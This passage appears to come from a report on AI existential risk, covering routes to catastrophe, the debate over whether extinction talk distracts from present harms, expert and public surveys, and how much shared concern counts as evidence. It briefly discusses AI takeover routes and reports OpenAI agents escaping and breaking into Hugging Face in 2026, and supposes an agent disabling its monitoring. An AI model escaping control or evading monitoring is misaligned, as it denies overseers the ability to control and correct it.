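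Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe and calls all of them speculative. A few people, companies or states could use AI surveillance and automated armies to hold extreme power for a very long time. Organizations could keep handing decisions to AI, because those that refused would lose to competitors, until people could no longer take back control. Or a power-seeking AI system could take over more easily because society had already given AI so much power and was too disorganized to resist.

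Most of these routes end in a lasting bad order rather than ruins, so their final step is easier to believe than Kasirzadeh's. Surveillance and automated armies would directly help a regime survive, while a blackout would not stop people from repairing power lines once the fighting ends. Still, the regime would have to be permanent, not just long-lived, to count as an existential catastrophe. The takeover route also depends on an AI system that seeks power, and Bales says a polycrisis gives no independent reason to expect one.

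It is also unclear how crises that weaken governments could produce a government strong enough to control everyone. Bales suggests that some states might weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds another condition that must be met. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study, which seems right.

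### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If lesser harms can lead to existential catastrophe, people who fear the catastrophe have reason to work on those harms. But many critics make the *distraction argument*, which says that in practice, focusing on existential risk draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. One premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects, and the other is that these effects distract from present harms. The table gives each effect with their main reply:

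| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment in it | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives were already powerful, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
| AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks | There is limited evidence of this, and companies respond to present failures that hurt their brands |
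| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reply that even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger might increase attention to others. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abusive language from training data might reduce present harms but do little about existential risk.

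The comparison with tobacco is unconvincing, because tobacco executives denied the danger, while several heads of AI companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The reply about California is out of date, since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The two laws together are better evidence that a legislature can deal with both kinds of danger. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in training the largest models, but the replies can be judged on their merits.

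The strongest public statement of the argument that concern about extinction distracts from lesser harms is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their case on limited attention, not on hype or the motives of executives. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction by AI became a global priority, they argue, work on surveillance, cybersecurity, job losses and biased decisions would suffer. They point out that people spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also cause extinction, because such strikes are improbable and other problems are more urgent.

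*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, responds to similar criticism by asking why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term AI risks. That is a good response to anyone who thinks the two concerns are incompatible, but it doesn't address the point about limited attention, because a legislator who cares about both still has limited time to work on them.

Richards and colleagues also claim that making existential risk a priority may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry doesn't follow from limited attention alone, since a month of hearings on either superintelligence or job losses is a month not spent on the other. It holds only if extinction is so improbable that neglecting it matters little, or if work on present harms also protects against extinction. Richards and colleagues believe both, but someone who puts the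 chance of extinction at 10% has no reason to accept the first and may well doubt the second. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is.

They accept that AI could contribute to the deaths of millions, for example through flawed software in a nuclear strike system, and they want more work on preventing this, so their argument is not an objection to the intermediate case. But the same reasoning could apply to that case too, because a legislator who spends a year on disasters that kill 100,000 people has less time to address unfair loan decisions.

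### What the experiments can and can't settle

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people forget about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

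Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the institutions that concern Richards and colleagues. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. An experiment with headlines also can't reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage and lobbying.

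In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of them work for groups that want to mobilize the public, which gives them a practical reason to find out what works but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, warnings of extinction have not drawn public attention away from other AI harms for long.

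The evidence on funding gives little support to the distraction argument. In November 2023, about five months after the extinction statement, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work focused mostly on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also point to continued funding for AI ethics organizations. But nobody knows how much these organizations would have received without the debate about extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in almost every question about AI, so funding for work on bias could have grown even if that debate limited the increase.

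The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held within days of Biden's order, better supports the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. An international summit has some reason to focus on dangers that cross borders, but these discussions still took up ministers' time. By contrast, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI policy, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

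Effects on expertise are the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what a researcher would have studied instead. Some expertise is useful for both concerns. Kasirzadeh's example is methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers, which researchers first applied to social harms such as bias and later extended to existential risk. But a specialist in employment discrimination can't easily switch to studying whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

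### Can the same measures serve both?

The conflict would matter less if the same measures worked against both lesser harms and existential risk. Richards and colleagues think that work on present problems may well prevent extinction too, and Swoboda and colleagues think that regulating present harms may help. Kasirzadeh is more cautious and recommends two approaches. She thinks that accumulative risks call for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, while decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons.

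Incident reporting is probably the best example of a measure that addresses both lesser harms and existential risk. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California about a loss of control that injures even one person. Hospitals and banks could use such reports to fix the weakness that an escaped agent exploited, and researchers could use them to estimate how often agents escape. If a reporting system cost $50 million a year, its benefits would exceed its cost if it prevented four expected deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each. People who give existential risk no weight could support it on those grounds, and others could count any reduction in existential risk as an additional benefit.

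Better security has the same advantage. Stronger isolation might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, and it would matter even more for a more capable agent. Richards and colleagues give the further example of a rule that keeps autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

People with different concerns about AI can support the same measure, such as incident reporting, but want different things from it. Someone worried about consumer losses would want reports of billing errors that affect millions of people. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want reports of harmless near misses, such as an agent that disabled its monitoring and then did nothing. A regulator with 20 inspectors would have to decide which reports to read first.

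The priorities diverge sharply over whether companies should be free to publish powerful models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. Richards and colleagues accept that restrictions make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous AI from escaping human control, but they warn that the same restrictions could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A person concerned only with lesser harms would have to weigh those drawbacks against the fraud and other crimes that downloadable models make easier, and might support or oppose restrictions. A person who thinks a published model could one day help to end humanity would not consider more competition among AI companies worth that risk.

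People who agree about existential risk can still disagree about how to reduce it. Bales suggests that the first priority might be to limit concentrated power, since it is central to the routes to catastrophe he describes. Central control of advanced AI could reduce the risk of a decisive takeover, but it would give the government or company in charge much of the power that he wants to keep divided.

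## What surveys of experts and the public have found

Two teams that surveyed AI researchers asked different questions, so their results can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In the other, about half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent, at 10% or more.

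### What worries researchers most

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of people who had recently written papers on AI. The team emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted about 3,700 answers by topic, sometimes putting one answer under two or three topics. These are some of the results:

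| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominates. The last figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team might have put a fear of losing control of a superintelligent system under "alignment and control", or under smaller topics such as advanced AI (2.0%), general safety fears (1.6%) or human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these topics add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer can count under several topics and some of the answers may not have been about extinction.

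Naming a top worry is also different from estimating a probability. Someone might be certain that AI will spread misinformation and also think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity. If that person names misinformation, perhaps because it is already happening, the results won't include the 10% estimate. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is possible, or even fairly likely.

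O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

The team also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. People can hold the majority view and still fear a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey in which 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

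O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of the people they invited finished it, and they analyzed replies from 4.3%. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the results are a weaker guide to opinion inside AI companies.

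### How likely researchers think an existential catastrophe is

The higher figure comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% responded, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

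Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Other respondents saw one of two similar versions. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The main question is close to one about existential catastrophe, but the answers don't show how much of the 10% is for extinction.

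The median estimate of the risk rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when only a small share of respondents change their minds.

AI Impacts also asked how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years. The table gives the share of researchers who found each one substantially or extremely concerning:

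| Development | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69% to 72% each |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

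This is the survey's most useful result for the intermediate case, because the same people rated both kinds of danger. Far more were concerned about engineered viruses and authoritarian control than about an AI system with the wrong goals. However, a concern rating combines how bad something would be with how likely it is. False information can also do anything from annoying people to starting a war, so the 83% who were concerned about it do not all expect a disaster.

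Researchers who worry about AI don't necessarily want to slow it down. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed some minds, but the surveys also asked different questions. A researcher could want companies to slow down their most advanced models without wanting slower progress in AI generally.

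### Who answers, and what they mean by 5%

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents several researchers' objections to the 2023 survey, which was very similar to the latest one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from organizations connected with effective altruism and had not invited researchers from AI ethics conferences.

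AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey, mainly against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer. About 15% of the people invited responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people with no special interest in the subject would take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few could have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median among the rest was still 5%.

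That answers the worry about enthusiasts well, but it doesn't cover people like Dietterich who didn't respond because they disliked the questions. A very small informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. If they did, and all of them put the risk at zero while the other nonrespondents resembled the people who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. That was 5%, the same as the recorded median. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the other nonrespondents, who outnumbered the people who answered by about five to one.

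It is hard to know whether people mean the percentages they give. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are probably more used to thinking about probabilities than the public is, and AI Impacts got similar answers from them to several versions of its question. But those versions changed details such as the time limit, not the scale on which people answered. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

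Self-selection can also push the numbers far higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, measured before it began with a question adapted from AI Impacts. In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

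Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Since those companies now publish less, the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few of their employees.

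Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Treating the models as additional experts would therefore count some of the same researchers twice.

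### Eighteen risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe

Questions about extinction leave out the disasters that humanity would survive. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues includes them, although its top severity level (at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) also covers extinction. In late 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels for each risk they rated. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

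Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level within five years. With them, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The next table shows the average chance of a catastrophe from four of the risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
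| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The researchers described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. They invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so some averages come from as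 few as 34 people.

The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. If nine experts said 3% and a tenth said 93%, the average would be 12%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are only beliefs. Nobody has checked whether events that these experts give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 estimates into an overall probability of catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers might have contributed to it. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If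 the risks overlapped as much as possible, it would be only 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely risk.

But however much the risks overlap, the estimates imply that on average at least 1.8 of them will reach the top level by late 2030. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, each catastrophe would have to fall under more than eight headings on average.

How believable that is depends on whether the experts pictured single disasters or five-year totals. AI seems very unlikely to cause several disasters with a million deaths each by 2030. But $20 billion a year of AI-assisted fraud would reach the top level in five years. If the experts counted totals, many of the 18 estimates could be reasonable, but they would be a poor guide to the chance of mass deaths.

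### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The participants included specialists in AI and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. Their median forecasts for the period to 2100 were:

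| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The two groups remained far apart after months of discussion, but both considered a catastrophe several times as likely as extinction. Subtracting the extinction column from the catastrophe column gives about 9% for the experts and a little under 2% for the superforecasters as the chance of an AI catastrophe that doesn't end in extinction. These figures are approximate, because medians can't strictly be subtracted. They also leave out disasters that kill fewer than about 800 million people, which make up most of the intermediate range.

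Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own experts' figures. The tournament's higher threshold could explain much of the gap. Under the power law used earlier for disaster sizes, an event with a 10% chance of killing at least a million people would have a 0.35% chance of killing at least 800 million if α is 0.5, and about a 0.01% chance if α is 1. These results match the tournament's range partly by luck, since the Delphi threshold also includes financial losses and the tournament counted all AI catastrophes together.

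Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These misjudgments make the low forecasts of catastrophe less reassuring, but faster progress in mathematics doesn't by itself show how many people AI is likely to kill.

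FRI now runs a standing panel of experts who periodically answer questions about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty.

In late spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, draws on FRI's surveys to discuss whether AI will kill everyone. It concludes that this probably won't happen but that the odds are worryingly high. FRI's question includes disasters that 90% of people would survive, so someone who gives a high estimate in response need not think extinction is equally likely.

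The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, in which it compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is different, because an expert who was sure that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference.

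### What the public thinks

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were somewhat or very likely to lose control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

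The 53% is hard to reconcile with Coleman and colleagues' finding that American participants gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction from any cause this century. The samples and questions differ, but the answer format probably matters too. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity might call that "somewhat likely", because 5% is high for such a terrible outcome. A poll with only verbal answer options can't distinguish this person from someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.

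Polls about specific harms find even wider concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 77% worried that people could use AI to cause political chaos, and 71% were concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Both figures are well above YouGov's 53%, but it is easier to agree that something is worrying than that it is likely. A fair comparison would require asking the same people how likely they think each harm is.

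Experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Job losses were an exception among the harms, since 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2023 survey of the British public. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, about three times the share among researchers. More than a third of the public saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The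 comparison is rough, because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later.

The public's greater pessimism doesn't seem to come from expecting more powerful AI. Portfolio reports that in FRI's surveys, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. All of these polls of the public took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show how that summer's incidents affected opinion.

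## When shared concern is evidence that the concern is justified

Most Americans in recent polls worry about AI, but that doesn't prove the worry is justified. Many people in Salem, Massachusetts, worried about witches in 1692. James Lewis makes this objection in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an opinion piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He opens with a saying that a foolish thing is still foolish if 50 million people say it, and he calls the existential threat from AI nonsense.

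Lewis is right about the logic, but evidence rarely entails anything. A forecast of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella even though it doesn't entail rain. According to the *argument from expert opinion*, the fact that many informed people believe in a risk is likewise evidence that the risk is real. In AI Impacts' version, the people best placed to judge existential risk from AI include AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in AI risk, and these groups' median estimates of the risk are often between 0.4% and 5%.

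AI Impacts also offers the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none it knows of has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. This removes the usual reason for deferring to experts, though it doesn't show that the groups are wrong. People trust a doctor's prognosis partly because doctors have seen what happened to earlier patients, but there are no earlier cases of a civilization developing advanced AI for forecasters to learn from.

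The argument from expert opinion also persuades few people. In AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. The expert-opinion argument did worst at raising their estimates, behind even a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. One reader suggested that this was because the argument cited a figure of 5%, while participants had started at a median of 11%. If so, they responded sensibly, because an expert estimate of 5% is a reason to move towards 5%, which for someone at 11% means lowering their estimate.

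### What one person's concern is worth

Suppose you think some danger has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, 80% of informed people will voice concern, and if it isn't, 60% will anyway, perhaps because the technology is new and frightening. You ask one of them, and she voices concern.

Out of 100 such dangers, 20 are real, and she would be concerned about 16 of them. She would also be concerned about 48 of the 80 that are not real. So 16 of the 64 dangers that concern her, or 25%, are real, and her concern should raise your estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 25%.

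Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds after hearing her = odds before × (chance of concern if the danger is real ÷ chance of concern if it isn't)

Here, multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 80/60 gives odds of 1 to 3. If people would be equally concerned whether or not the concern is justified, the fraction is 1 and their concern is not evidence that it is justified.

Ten independent concerned people would raise the probability of danger from 20% to about 82%. If only seven of the ten were concerned, it would fall slightly, to 19%. Each unconcerned person halves the odds, because only 20% of people would be unconcerned about a real danger, compared with 40% if there were none. A worried majority is therefore evidence of danger only if more people worry than would if there were no danger, and nobody knows how many people would worry about AI if it were safe.

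### Condorcet's jury

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

- *Independence:* whether one judge is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.
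- *Competence:* every judge has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each of eleven judges is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 75%

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. With 101 judges it is about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of the eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Adding judges makes a competent group better and an incompetent one worse.

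Condorcet's theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, such as the break-even question in cost-benefit analysis of whether the yearly chance of a disaster with 100,000 deaths is above 1 in 7,100. It doesn't apply directly to "how likely is an AI disaster?", because the answer is a number. AI Impacts' counterargument is a reason to doubt that AI experts would be right about break-even questions more than half the time.

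Independence is even harder to satisfy. A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem, in which a group can't be more reliable than its shared evidence. If that evidence supports the right answer in 80% of cases and misleads them in the rest, even a million judges will be right only about 80% of the time.

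### A thousand experts who count as ten

For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much is lost when experts make the same mistakes. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take it from earlier work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. If every pair among J experts has the same correlation ρ, averaging their opinions is as good as averaging those of n independent experts, where

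n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of just 0.1, n is 1,000/100.9, or 9.9. Adding another million experts would not bring it above 10.

Actual correlations are often much higher. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their average correlation was 0.60, so the 13 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the formula is for correlations between forecasters' *errors*, and good forecasts also resemble one another because they are close to the truth. Still, Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) says that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information,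 and *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports sharply diminishing gains from averaging more professional forecasters.

A survey of 1,500 AI researchers is good evidence of what AI researchers think, because a large sample reduces sampling error. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because most of them have read the same arguments about AI risk. If those arguments share a flaw, a bigger survey will measure its effect on researchers' opinions more precisely but won't correct for it.

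### How worry spreads without new evidence

People can also agree because they copy one another's beliefs, which is called an *information cascade*. Later believers then add little evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

To apply their model to warnings, suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and people decide one after another whether to warn about it. Each person has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and can see whether earlier people warned, but not why.

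1. Ann's evidence points to danger, so she warns.
2. Bob's evidence points to safety. It exactly cancels what he can infer from Ann's warning, so he tosses a coin and ends up warning too.
3. Carol's evidence also points to safety. But she sees two warnings and doesn't know about the coin, so she concludes that danger is more likely and warns.
4. Dan realizes that Carol would have warned whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and he warns, as does everyone after him.

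Two of the first three pieces of evidence pointed to safety, yet a thousand people may now be warning of danger. Cascades start quickly in this model, with a 76% chance that Carol will ignore her own evidence. The crowd is right only about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for Ann alone. If all thousand had shared their evidence instead of just their conclusions, they would almost certainly have been right.

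A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes a real case in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also explains that cascades depend on coarse choices. When people can adjust their behavior to small differences in their evidence, others can work out what that evidence was. A private survey that asks for a percentage is therefore better evidence than a public statement that people either sign or don't, although respondents may still have got their percentages from someone famous.

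The order in which people speak also matters. A person who seems only slightly better informed than the rest can start a cascade by speaking first. According to the Talmud, judges on the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this danger. The anonymous rounds of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study help in a different way, by letting participants see one another's reasons. This may make their final answers better informed than their first ones, but it also makes them less independent.

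Cascades are fragile. Everyone in a cascade has reason to know that it rests on little evidence, so a modest amount of new public information can end it. If a worry has survived years of such information, copying is less likely to explain it.

Repetition can also make a danger seem more likely, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this can produce an *availability cascade*, in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. Some people are persuaded by what others appear to believe, while some hide their doubts to stay on good terms with others. Activists may try to start the process deliberately, sometimes with good results.

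The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was evidence about the risk from escaped agents, but repeated coverage of it was not further evidence. It is sensible to count each incident once, however often one hears about it.

### Who joins a field, and who profits from its conclusions

Experts may also agree because of who became an expert. In a 2009 survey of academic philosophers, more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The specialists may know better arguments, but believers are probably also more interested in the subject.

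Selection can have a very large effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students are worried about AI. If 40% of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gets 20 worried people and 19 unworried ones. The share who are worried is then 51% in the field, compared with 5% among the students, even though no one has learned anything new. Selection can also make a group less worried, since people who think advanced AI is dangerous may refuse to help build it, which leaves AI companies with less worried staff.

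Commercial interests are just as hard to interpret. Lewis thinks companies and commentators use predictions of doom to get attention. An AI company might exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful, or deny it to avoid regulation, and a security company can sell more protection to frightened customers. By Bayes' rule, a warning that a company would give whether or not it was true isn't evidence, though it could still be true. Statements against a company's interest, such as those of the security firms that saw no surge in attacks in October 2026, deserve more weight.

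### Choosing between experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He proposed five kinds of evidence, which amount to these questions:

1. Whose arguments are better, including their replies to the other side?
2. How many other experts agree, and did they reach their views independently?
3. What do qualified outsiders, such as the institutions that award credentials, think of each expert?
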